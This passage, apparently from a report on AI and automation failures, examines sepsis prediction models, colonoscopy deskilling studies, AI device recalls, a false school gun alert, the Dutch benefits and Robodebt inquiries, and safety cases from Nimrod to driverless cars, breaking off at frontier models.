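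Long use could also have the opposite effect. A radiologist who works with the same software for a year may learn that it makes more errors on dense tissue or images from old scanners, and check those images closely. Participants using a tool for the first time have no chance to learn this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength and duration of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions.

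Most randomised trials of language models in diagnosis have used written cases that do not change while the doctor thinks, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out. In a real consultation, a patient's objection, a new test result or a colleague's question could expose a wrong suggestion, but interruptions in a busy clinic could stop anyone from noticing it.

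To measure how well staff catch errors over time, a hospital could mix practice cases into the normal workload and add a few known errors to its tool's output on them. It could then compare how many of these errors staff catch in the first week and after six months. The added errors would have to be rare, since Bainbridge warned that operators will stop trusting a computer if they see it fail more often than it really does.

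## Field studies and public inquiries

Researchers who cannot plant errors on a working ward can study the records that hospitals, schools and government departments already keep. They can compare a model's scores with what happened to the patients, or compare the same doctors' work before and after they started using a tool. After a public scandal, an inspector or a commission may read internal emails and question officials. These methods cover months or years of ordinary use, which experiments rarely do, but many other things can change in that time.

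### A sepsis model on real wards

Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to American hospitals, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals used it. The first version was a penalised logistic regression, a simple kind of machine learning that adds up weighted facts about a patient to produce a risk score.

Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model in *External validation of a widely implemented proprietary sepsis prediction model in hospitalized patients* (2021). They compared the model's scores during 38,455 hospital stays with a record of which patients developed sepsis. At an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model missed 67 per cent of the 2,552 cases, yet raised alerts for 18 per cent of all patients. About 88 per cent of those alerts were false alarms. Doctors had also spotted many of the sick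 patients themselves. The model flagged a patient whom doctors had failed to treat promptly with antibiotics in only 7 per cent of the sepsis cases.

The model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the probability that a patient who develops sepsis will have a higher score than one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Results at other hospitals varied widely, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for the first version in outside tests.

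One likely reason for the gap is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. *The bait and switch behind AI risk prediction tools* explains that Epic's own evaluation counted predictions made after such an order as successes, although a doctor who has ordered antibiotics doesn't need a warning. The essay goes too far in saying that these patients had already been diagnosed with sepsis, because doctors prescribe antibiotics for many lesser infections. But an order usually means someone already suspects an infection, so the model was partly predicting what the staff already knew.

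Epic replied in 2021 that the tool's usefulness came from hospitals' procedures around it. It also released a second version in November 2022, a more flexible type of model that trains on each hospital's own past patients and uses a recognised clinical definition of sepsis, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the old and new versions of the model on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. The new version did better at every site, with AUCs ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. But with its thresholds set to catch 60 per cent of cases, staff would still have to deal with between 21 and 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis in the next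 12 hours.

The alert threshold needed to catch 60 per cent of cases also differed between sites. It was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so Michigan would have missed many more patients if it had used Emory's setting. Epic also advises hospitals not to rely on the new model's score in a patient's first hour until a blood count is available. Between 10 and 30 per cent of the patients with sepsis met the criteria in that hour without a blood count, so they had no usable score beforehand.

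In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations were still using the original. Four years had passed since the Michigan results, and nearly three since Epic released the better model. The remaining problem at hospitals still using the original is organisational, because they haven't adopted a technical improvement that already exists.

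A more accurate model would have caught more cases, but neither study measured how many patients were harmed by missed alerts. A randomised trial by Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) suggests that procedures matter too, as Epic argued, and that a mediocre model can do some good if staff are ready to act on its alerts. In a Cleveland emergency department that used Epic's early warning system, some patients' alerts went to both doctors and pharmacists. Those patients received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for patients whose alerts were hidden.

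### Colonoscopy before and after AI

A doctor performing a colonoscopy looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious areas on the video as the doctor works. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines how doctors who regularly used such a tool performed without it.

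*Augmentation or erosion* compares colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres did without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced an AI tool. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of the 795 earlier procedures and 22.4 per cent of the 648 later ones. After adjustment for other differences, the odds of finding one were 31 per cent lower in the later period (95 per cent confidence interval 11 to 47 per cent).

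This looks like the loss of skill that Bainbridge predicted for plant operators, but the study had no comparison group of clinics without AI, so a change in the season or in the kinds of patients could have contributed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggested workload as another explanation. The total number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, and busier doctors may find less. Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may have got used to waiting for the tool to alert them, rather than lost any skill in three months.

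A Norwegian trial has since found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three periods: before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows the share of procedures in which doctors found a polyp (a growth of any type) of at least 5 mm.

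| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors improved by a statistically significant amount with AI, but their results in the first and last phases did not differ significantly. The experienced doctors' results did not change significantly at any point.

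This is good evidence against a large, general loss of skill, but it does not refute the Polish result. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors is compatible with a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 colonoscopies or fewer in the last phase. The trial also ignored polyps smaller than 5 mm, so it would have missed any decline limited to those. Since AI had not helped the experienced doctors, they may never have come to depend on it. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so rival research groups with opposing views do not explain the difference.

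Neither study followed patients to see whether more of them developed cancer. Finding more adenomas lowers that risk, so a real fall in detection would matter. The decline in Poland occurred in procedures where the tool was off, so a more accurate tool could not have prevented it, and doctors might rely even more on a better one. Hospitals could instead schedule regular sessions without AI and track each doctor's results, which would also show whether they have a problem.

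### Recalls of medical devices

Recall records cover far more products than any one hospital can study. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Lee and colleagues examined 950 AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them accounted for 182 recalls. The most common reason was a diagnostic or measurement error, and about 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

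Lee and colleagues link these early recalls to a lack of clinical validation, which tests how well a device works on patients. Most such devices reach the American market by a route that does not usually require a clinical trial. A trial would plausibly have exposed some of the faults, and it would have had the best chance of finding those that surfaced within a year.

The link is still only a correlation. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90 per cent of the recalls. Their devices may be worse, but these companies may also sell more units and have larger departments looking for faults. A recall is also a poor measure of harm, because a company can recall a device before it hurts anyone.

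More accurate software would have made many of these recalls unnecessary, so this evidence favours technical explanations more than the other cases here do. That is partly because companies issue recalls for faults in the product, so recalls don't capture organisational failures such as a hospital having too few nurses to respond to alerts.

### A false gun alert in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, a student named Taki Allen was eating Doritos with friends outside Kenwood High School in Maryland while waiting for a lift home after football practice. At 7.04 p.m., Omnilert, an AI system that checked the school's camera footage for guns, raised an alert about him.

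*What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports that Omnilert's own monitoring staff looked at the alert and forwarded it. It went to 15 people, five from the school system and ten from the county police. By 7.06 p.m. two of the district's safety officials and a police liaison officer had reviewed the images and cancelled the alert, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). At 7.17 p.m. the principal, unaware of the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because school hours were over. The first police officer reached the school at 7.23 p.m., responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

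Four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials in November 2026. They allege that officers pointed guns at them, ordered them to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. No court has yet ruled on their claims.

**The software's error.** Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education reported in November 2025 that the bag alone had not set off the alert. According to The Banner, investigators attributed the alert to the way Allen moved his hand and the angle at which he held it. Omnilert said the lighting on the bag had helped make it look like a gun. According to the lawsuit, the software put the probability of a gun at 90 per cent.

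Omnilert and the school district both said the system had worked as intended, because it is meant to pass possible threats to people for review. One false alarm, like a sepsis tool's occasional miss, is not necessarily a technical defect, and this district had received thousands of alerts. The inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring service filtered out 96 per cent of the objects the software flagged. Of the alerts that reached the district over two years, fewer than 1 per cent required a call to the police.

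The lawsuit cites that last figure to argue that more than 99 per cent of the alerts were false positives. Matthews points out that this does not follow, because some alerts showed replica weapons or objects that staff had good reason to check. Still, guns in schools are rare enough that false alarms will far outnumber real ones even if the software is very good. If each of the 9,500 cameras counted by the inspector general produced one false alarm a year, the system would raise 26 a day.

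**Human failures**
The district had made its safety officials responsible for either validating an alert and calling the police or cancelling it. Principals received alerts only "for awareness purposes", but nothing stopped a principal from setting off a police response through the school's officer, so anyone who missed the safety officials' decision could still act against it.

Training was also weak. Investigators heard that administrators had received in-person training before the system went live, but could not confirm it because the district supplied no attendance records. Nobody had received individual training.

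The design of the messages made the mistake easier. The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could cause someone to overlook the text announcing a cancellation. The principal noticed the cancellation only after the police had cleared the school grounds. The police department's own liaison officer had helped to cancel the alert, but the precinct still sent officers.

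A more accurate model would have prevented this incident, because there would have been no alert to misread, but the same weaknesses would have remained for the next false alarm. *Incident 1267* in the AI Incident Database records that a later alert at nearby Parkville High School led officers to search the school and staff to move students to a supervised area. Making the software less sensitive would reduce such alarms but could cause it to miss real guns. Omnilert also faces a lawsuit over a fatal school shooting in Nashville in January 2025, in which a student alleges that the system failed to detect the gun.

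At Kenwood, people corrected the software's mistake within two minutes, so better communication would have been enough to prevent the harm. The inspector general's recommendations therefore include reviewing how many people receive alerts, having everyone view them in the company's app instead of by text, and training staff and police twice a year. The Lawyers' Committee, which represents the students, goes further on its *Omnilert* page, proposing that the police dispatch system log cancellations automatically and that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending anyone.

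The inspector general also found no racial bias, reasoning that the software analyses moving objects and does not use race or gender. That reasoning is incomplete, because software that never receives a person's race can still make more mistakes with darker skin or in certain neighbourhoods. Only a comparison of error rates would show whether it does. The grandfather of Allen, who is Black, asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which no test of the software can answer.

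### Benefits, debts and beaches

Official inquiries into the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, both often listed as AI disasters, focused much more on law and management than on software.

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a learning algorithm, a modest form of AI, to score benefit applications for the risk of error or fraud. Its inputs included nationality, and in 2020 the Dutch data protection authority ruled that this use of nationality data had been unlawful and discriminatory. The system seems to have worked much as intended, since the tax authority chose its inputs deliberately.

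*The bait and switch behind AI risk prediction tools* says that the tax authority used the algorithm to wrongly accuse 30,000 parents, and that nobody could override it. The parliamentary committee that investigated the affair gave a broader explanation in its report *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020). Officials applied the rules on an all-or-nothing basis, so a parent who had failed to pay a small part of the childcare costs might have to repay a whole year's benefit. They also treated all parents who used a suspect childcare agency as possible fraudsters. The committee criticised the tax authority, ministers, the parliament that had passed the law, and the administrative courts that had upheld its harsh application for years.

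A more accurate algorithm would have sent fewer honest families to investigators. But it would not have helped parents who came under suspicion because of their childcare agency, or changed the penalty for a small mistake. Dobbe's analysis of the scandal, described earlier, focused on the risk-scoring system, so it could explain why the system flagged certain families but not why the consequences were so severe.

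From 2015, Australia's Robodebt scheme, which was not AI in the modern sense, compared the income people had reported while receiving welfare with their yearly income in tax records. Where the two disagreed, the government often divided the yearly figure evenly among 26 fortnights and treated the result as what the person had actually earned in each one.

Suppose a woman earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. She correctly reported no income while on benefits. Averaging her income over the year gives A$500 a fortnight, so the system calculates that she failed to report that amount each fortnight while on benefits and sends her a bill. She then has to find old payslips to prove that she owes nothing. Before the scheme, staff would more often have checked with employers.

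The computer averaged people's income correctly, as officials had specified, but the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that this averaging was not consistent with social security law, and that the cabinet approved the proposal without being told. The scheme continued until late 2019, and the government took A$721 million from people before it agreed to pay the money back. More accurate calculations could not have made the scheme lawful. Officials would have had to replace the rule, for instance by using people's actual fortnightly earnings.

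Toronto had a much smaller problem that better software could have solved. *The bait and switch behind AI risk prediction tools* describes how the city used an AI tool to predict when its beaches were safe for swimming. The developer claimed over 90 per cent accuracy, but the beaches stayed open on most of the days when the water was unsafe. Both can be true. If the water is unsafe on 10 days out of 100, a tool that always predicts safe water is 90 per cent accurate but misses every unsafe day.

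City officials never checked the tool's performance during the summer, although the daily water tests it replaced had been more accurate. When questioned, they said a person always made the final decision, but they did not say how often that person had overruled the tool. The technical defect put swimmers at risk, and the risk lasted all season because officials did not check the tool.

### What observation can and cannot separate

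Field studies can reveal problems that no short experiment would produce, such as a hospital still running a model years after its maker replaced it. But causes are hard to separate in both field studies and inquiries, partly because a tool changes the work and the records that researchers use to judge the tool.

The sepsis studies show how this happens. Wong and colleagues counted patients as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered a laboratory culture and antibiotics. An alert can prompt a doctor to order both, which would make the model appear correct even if the patient did not have sepsis. The 2026 study found no significant change in the sepsis rate after the new model was introduced, so this effect was probably small. The definition also counts patients as free of sepsis if nobody recognised or treated it, and these may be the patients whom the model and the staff failed most badly.

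A cleaner comparison is possible if an organisation introduces a tool at different times in different places. If Polish clinics had started using AI in a random order over two years, researchers could have compared clinics that had it with clinics still waiting, in the same season and under similar pressure. Wong and colleagues thought that, ideally, both sepsis models would have run with their alerts hidden from staff, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts to care for patients.

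Inquiries begin after the harm and usually examine one organisation, so they cannot compare it with organisations that avoided the harm. The Royal Commission could show that officials received legal warnings and went ahead, but it had no similar department that stopped after the same warnings to compare them with, because a scheme that never starts rarely attracts an inquiry.

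## Reviews of safety cases and of the evidence behind them

Engineers are supposed to write a safety case before a system goes into use. It records which hazards they expected and why they thought their precautions would be enough. After an accident, a reviewer can compare this record with what happened and see whether the engineers missed the hazard, left it unresolved or relied on an untested assumption. Reviewers can also look for these weaknesses before any accident.

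### How a safety case is built

A safety case starts from a claim, for example that a tool is acceptably safe for sorting patients' messages at six named surgeries. Engineers divide the claim into smaller ones until they can support each with evidence, such as a test result or a maintenance record. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence supports each small claim and why the small claims together establish the large one. The context specifies who will use the system, where and for what. Assumptions are statements the engineers take to be true without showing that they are.

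According to the Health Foundation's *Using safety cases in industry and healthcare*, the core of a safety case should demonstrate that the organisation has identified all the risks, put suitable controls in place and set up a way to monitor whether they keep working. The first is the hardest to demonstrate, because no test can show that a list of risks is complete.

European regulators used to ask mainly whether a company had followed prescriptive safety codes. Kelly (2003) describes how responsibility moved to developers and operators, who now have to argue that their systems are acceptably safe. Because these arguments are often hard to follow, Kelly presents Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram in which lines connect each claim to the supporting claims and evidence below it. This makes unsupported claims easy to spot, but the diagram cannot show whether the evidence is any good.

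### A small case for a triage tool

Suppose six doctors' surgeries want an AI tool to read the messages patients send through a website and sort them into an urgent queue and a routine one. A doctor phones urgent patients at once, and a nurse reads the routine queue by the end of the day. The safety case's main claim is that this arrangement is acceptably safe. The table shows what the case relies on and how each part could be wrong without anyone noticing.

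| Part of the case | What the surgeries rely on | How it could be wrong unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Adults write in English about their own symptoms | Parents start writing about their children, and nothing in the software stops them |
| Claim 1 | The tool sends at least 98% of emergencies to the urgent queue | Missed patients go straight to a hospital, and the surgeries never hear about the error |
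| Evidence for claim 1 | It caught 99 of the 100 emergencies in a set of 2,000 old messages | The doctors who labelled the messages may have overlooked the same emergencies as the tool |
| Claim 2 | The nurse catches any remaining emergencies the same day | The nurse comes to trust the tool and skims the routine queue |
| Evidence for claim 2 | A written procedure and training records | The nurse attended the course, but nobody has measured how many errors the nurse finds |
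| Claim 3 | If the tool fails, messages go to a receptionist | A tool that slows down without stopping may hold messages for hours |
| Evidence for claim 3 | The vendor switched the tool off and the messages got through | The vendor tested only a complete shutdown |
| Assumption | The model in use is the one the vendor tested | The vendor updates it overnight |
| Argument | The three claims are enough to support the main claim | Nobody thought of a patient who gets worse and writes again, and whose second message the tool files with the first |

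The test for claim 1 included too few emergencies to show that the tool catches at least 98 per cent of them, even though it caught 99 of the 100. A tool that catches only about 95 per cent would do this well in about one test in 20. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the tool catches at least 98 per cent, the vendor would need about 149 emergencies in a row without a miss.

A reviewer who only reads the document could find this statistical weakness and the gap between training records and the nurse's actual performance. To find the other weaknesses, the reviewer would have to spend a day with the nurse, ask the vendor for a list of updates and trace what happened to patients in the routine queue. Such checks can come late, as hospitals had been using Epic's sepsis model for years before outside researchers published their test of it at Michigan.

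### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230, a British reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Helmand Province in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry that produced *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

In a speech looking back on the Nimrod review, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) calls the loss of the aircraft a pure technical failure whose deeper causes were organisational and managerial. Most of the wreckage disappeared, but photographs and recording equipment survived. Fuel most likely overflowed while the Nimrod was refuelling from another aircraft, and then met a very hot pipe. Engineers had installed the pipe in about 1969, extended the system in about 1979, and fitted permanent equipment for refuelling in flight in about 1989.

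New regulations in 2002 required safety cases for military aircraft. Between 2001 and 2005, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, and the Ministry of Defence team responsible for the aircraft carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the review's summary, which describes a widespread belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who held this belief treated the safety case as paperwork.

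Those 30 years were weaker evidence than they seemed. For roughly the first 20, the aircraft lacked the permanent refuelling equipment, and the RAF began to use its Nimrods much more heavily only in the late 1990s. Fuel had also leaked in the 1970s and 1980s without causing alarm. Haddon-Cave calls this an example of the normalisation of deviance, Vaughan's term for the process at NASA. In November 2004 a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, which, according to the review, should have been a "wake up call".

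The safety case did list the fire hazard, as Hazard H73. But BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", and H73 was both. Haddon-Cave found that the company deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards it had left in this state, and gave the impression at handover meetings in 2004 that it had finished the job. The ministry's team did not read the reports carefully and later classed H73 as "Tolerable". QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports.

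The people who flew and maintained the aircraft might have objected, but they had no part in writing the safety case and very few knew it existed. *Probative Blindness*, a paper on safety work of this kind, argues more generally that an organisation can put great effort into safety activities while its beliefs about safety drift away from reality, and that the activities themselves can hide problems.

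Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss. This is plausible, because the hazard already had a number and only needed a proper assessment, but it assumes that the ministry would then have paid for a repair. The review describes a defence logistics organisation preoccupied with cutting its costs by 20 per cent in five years, so a well-argued warning might have met resistance.

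The review recommended keeping safety cases, but renaming them "Risk Cases" and giving front-line staff a major role in writing them. Many of its criticisms had been made before. At the inquiry into the 1999 rail crash at Ladbroke Grove in London, a former railway inspector had complained that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

### The pilot response that Boeing assumed

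The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS, which adjusted the tail to bring the nose down when a sensor showed the aircraft meeting the air at too steep an angle. On flights in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, false sensor readings caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

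Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated when it should not. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reports that Boeing assumed pilots would readily recognise the resulting movement, act immediately to relieve the force on their controls and follow a memorised procedure. On this basis Boeing classed the hazard as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The category determines how strict the design's safety requirements are.

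Boeing also tested pilots in a simulator. Its engineers made the tail move as MCAS would move it, but did not simulate the sensor fault that might cause this. On the accident flights, the false sensor readings also made the captain's control column shake and set off warnings that the speed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit differed. The accident pilots had to recognise several problems at once and work out which procedure to follow first, while the test pilots had only one problem to recognise. In the Indonesian crash, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes.

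On the same aircraft's previous flight, a different crew faced the same fault, eventually cut the power to the motor that moved the tail, and landed safely. But the NTSB notes that even this crew did not respond as Boeing had assumed. The agency recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure before relying on pilots to react correctly.

The Nimrod and MCAS cases matter to AI assurance because an AI developer can make the same mistakes, by leaving hazards unresolved or by getting approval from people who have not read the evidence. Neither the Nimrod's fuel system nor MCAS was AI, and MCAS followed fixed rules written by engineers. Many AI products also depend on a person to correct them. A developer who tests that person in a quiet room, with one obvious error at a time, leaves out much the same conditions as Boeing did.

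Boeing's assumptions followed official American guidance, and regulators approved the aircraft under certification rules rather than a British-style safety-case regime. Abolishing safety cases would therefore not by itself eliminate untested assumptions.

### Ten claims at 95 per cent

Suppose a safety case rests on ten claims, all of which must be true, and reviewers are 95 per cent confident in each. If the claims are independent, the probability that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or 0.599, so the reviewers should be only about 60 per cent confident in the whole case. To be 95 per cent confident in the whole case, they would need to be about 99.5 per cent confident in each claim.

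Independence here means that finding one claim false would not change the reviewers' confidence in the others. Real claims are seldom independent. If all ten depend entirely on the same test data, they may be either all true or all false, and confidence in the whole could be as high as 95 per cent. If no two of the claims could be false at once, it could be as low as 50 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that the main claim is true only if every smaller claim is true. With the surgeries' messages, the nurse may catch an emergency that the tool misses, so the main claim could still be true even if one of the smaller claims is false. This helps less if the nurse and the tool tend to miss the same patients.

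The 95 per cent figure is the least reliable part, because it is usually somebody's judgement. If the reviewers are overconfident and the right figure is 90 per cent, the result falls to 35 per cent. Researchers have proposed more elaborate ways to calculate confidence, but there is little evidence that these give trustworthy answers on real systems. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) treats probability as only one of four ways to judge a case, along with checking its logic, challenging it and examining the risks that remain.

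### How many miles without a death

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, calculated how far a car would have to be test-driven to replace such judgements with facts. The study used the American death rate for 2013, which was 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven. It calculated the distance at which a car with exactly this rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of avoiding any deaths.

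If R is the probability of driving one mile without a death, the probability of driving n miles without one is Rⁿ. Setting Rⁿ equal to 0.05 gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(R). With R equal to 1 − 0.0000000109, n is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

This figure depends on several assumptions:

- Nobody dies during the test. With one death, the distance rises to about 435 million miles.
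- Every mile carries the same risk, and what happens on one mile does not affect the next.
- The test miles are like the miles that customers will drive, with the same mixture of roads, weather and traffic.
- The car and its software stay the same throughout.
- The human death rate is known exactly. At the 2024 rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, 250 million would be enough.

The assumption about software is the hardest to satisfy, because developers update it often. If they restart the mile count after every update, they might never finish, but if they keep the old miles, they are assuming that the update made nothing worse, much as Shell's engineers assumed about the changed catalyst at Moerdijk.

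Even a successful test would show only that the car was probably no worse than human drivers. To estimate a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20 per cent, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths over about 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are much more common, so a few million miles without one would support a similar claim about them. However, a car that causes fewer minor injuries could still cause more deaths, for example if it drives gently in town but fails to detect stationary vehicles on a motorway.

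*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND and others for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The objection does not affect the 275 million miles, which come from the exact formula above. Kalra and Paddock used the normal approximation for the 8.8 billion miles, where there are enough deaths for it to work reasonably well. Their main conclusion seems to be right that before selling a car, developers cannot show by test-driving alone that it will kill fewer people. Developers also need simulations, engineering analysis and data on less serious events, each of which adds assumptions to the safety case.

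### Does arguing for safety distort the evidence?

Leveson is the best-known critic of safety cases. Her main complaint, in Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, and elsewhere, is confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret information as supporting what one already believes. Engineers whose job is to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. A regulator who reads a well-made argument may then adopt its reasoning instead of looking for what it leaves out. In a hazard analysis, by contrast, engineers start by asking how the system could hurt someone.

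The Nimrod case fits this criticism closely, since almost everyone involved assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) goes further, reporting research showing that it is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to write a safety case free of confirmation bias.

Defenders reply that an independent reviewer can correct for it. Peter Wilkinson, who helped regulate Britain's offshore oil industry after the 1988 Piper Alpha platform disaster, says in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that British and Australian offshore regulators insist on rigorous challenge for this reason, and that Leveson gives the regulator's role too little attention. Wilkinson is hardly neutral, since he helped build the system Leveson criticises, but his argument is sound if the challenge really takes place. The Nimrod had an independent adviser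 too. Independence helps only if reviewers read the evidence and have the time and expertise to find fault with it.

The computer scientist Peter Ladkin offered a different answer on an engineers' mailing list, in the thread *NYTimes* (2014). Ladkin asked why the specialists who approve civil aircraft designs in America do not suffer badly from confirmation bias if it is such a problem. Four years later, a 737 MAX crashed for the first time. The crash doesn't prove that bias caused Boeing's omission, but it makes civil aviation a less reassuring comparison. A contributor to a related thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, reported seeing no systematic bias among working safety assessors. Personal impressions are weak evidence of this, because people are bad at noticing a bias they share.

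Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, requires the team to search for "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false or why the evidence might not support it. The team records each defeater, then either shows that it is mistaken or changes the system or the argument. The team can also build a countercase, an argument that the system is unsafe.

For the triage tool, a countercase might be that the nurse misses most of the tool's errors. The surgeries could not rebut this with training records, so they would have to measure how many errors the nurse catches. This is an improvement, but a team with a deadline could fill its list with doubts that are easy to answer, just as BAE's engineers could write down H73 and leave it open. It would help if some of the doubts came from people who gain nothing from approval, including the nurse.

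### Whether safety cases reduce accidents

Nobody has shown convincingly that safety cases work. *Safety Cases*, a University of York paper by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, calls the evidence for the value of safety cases poor. This judgement is more telling than an opponent's would be, because York researchers developed much of the method.

The main study they found was a 2017 review by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill, which drew on published work and interviews with practitioners. It identified seven claimed benefits of assurance cases, a broader category that includes safety cases. These included being more comprehensive than conventional methods alone, organising information better and making it clearer who is responsible for what. The published work included very little systematic testing, and practitioners who have spent years writing assurance cases are likely to think them worthwhile.

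The NASA researcher Patrick Graydon has since derived narrower hypotheses from that review. One type of hypothesis is that a given form of argument brings a particular benefit to a particular user, compared with some alternative. Habli and colleagues welcome this but object that it leaves out the kind of system and the setting. A method that helps nuclear engineers over ten years may be useless to a software company that releases an update every week. They also want researchers to study how a safety case changes what engineers do, because it is otherwise hard to explain why a case worked in one place and failed in another.

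Accident statistics have not settled whether safety cases reduce accidents. Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson replied that she cited no source and that published North Sea figures do not support the claim. But those figures start in the late 1990s, several years after the rules changed, so they do not allow a before-and-after comparison. The effect of safety cases is also hard to isolate because disasters are rare, and a government that introduces safety cases after one usually makes other reforms at the same time.

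The evidence is somewhat better for a more modest benefit. A 2003 review by the consultancy Vectra, which Wilkinson quotes, found good support for the view that Britain's offshore rules improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. Some companies had never before examined their operations so systematically. However, the review was about perceived benefits, and opinions on safety culture were mixed.

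Research on healthcare also suggests that safety cases may be more useful for finding risks than for proving safety. Sujan and colleagues (2016) reviewed practice in six British industries and argued that hospitals should use safety cases to set out their risks, not to show regulators that care is acceptably safe. Liberati and colleagues (2023) saw some potential for safety cases in healthcare but thought the method might need modifying, especially for regulatory use. Some problems were beyond the control of even an organisation's leaders, and a more persuasive safety case cannot fix them.

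The Nimrod's safety case took four years and cost several hundred thousand pounds, so a fair test would compare a safety case with the best other use of the same money, such as more inspections or, at the surgeries, more of the nurse's time. Researchers could at least test whether safety cases help people find faults. They could give teams of engineers the same design with ten known flaws, have some teams write a safety case and others spend the same hours on hazard analysis, and count the flaws each team finds. This would test Leveson's criticism directly, though it would not show how many accidents either method prevents.

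### Safety cases for driverless cars

Uber had no formal safety plan at the time of the Tempe crash in 2018. Two years later, the American standards body UL published UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars. Under the standard, developers write a safety case for the whole system, including its maintenance and the way people use it, and have independent assessors examine it. The standard contains long lists of hazards and common mistakes for developers to consider, but it does not set a pass mark or a number of test miles.

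UL 4600 also calls for safety performance indicators, which measure whether a claim in the safety case still holds on the road. If the case relies on cars detecting cyclists at a certain distance, the developer has to keep measuring that distance. A decline would prompt a review of the safety case before anyone was hurt. This is a good answer to Haddon-Cave's complaint that safety cases go unused once written, provided that the developer chooses indicators that can show when a claim no longer holds.

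Outsiders can rarely judge whether the evidence supports a safety case. Aurora, an American company that develops driverless trucks, has published the framework of its safety case. The main claims are that its trucks are proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. Readers can check the framework for missing topics, but they cannot tell whether the claims are true because most of the evidence is not public.

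### Safety cases for frontier models

Safety cases are harder to make for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, because a safety case is supposed to cover a given use in a given setting. The developer of a triage tool can say that it is for adults at six surgeries, but a frontier model may have hundreds of millions of users, who ask it for everything from recipes to computer code.

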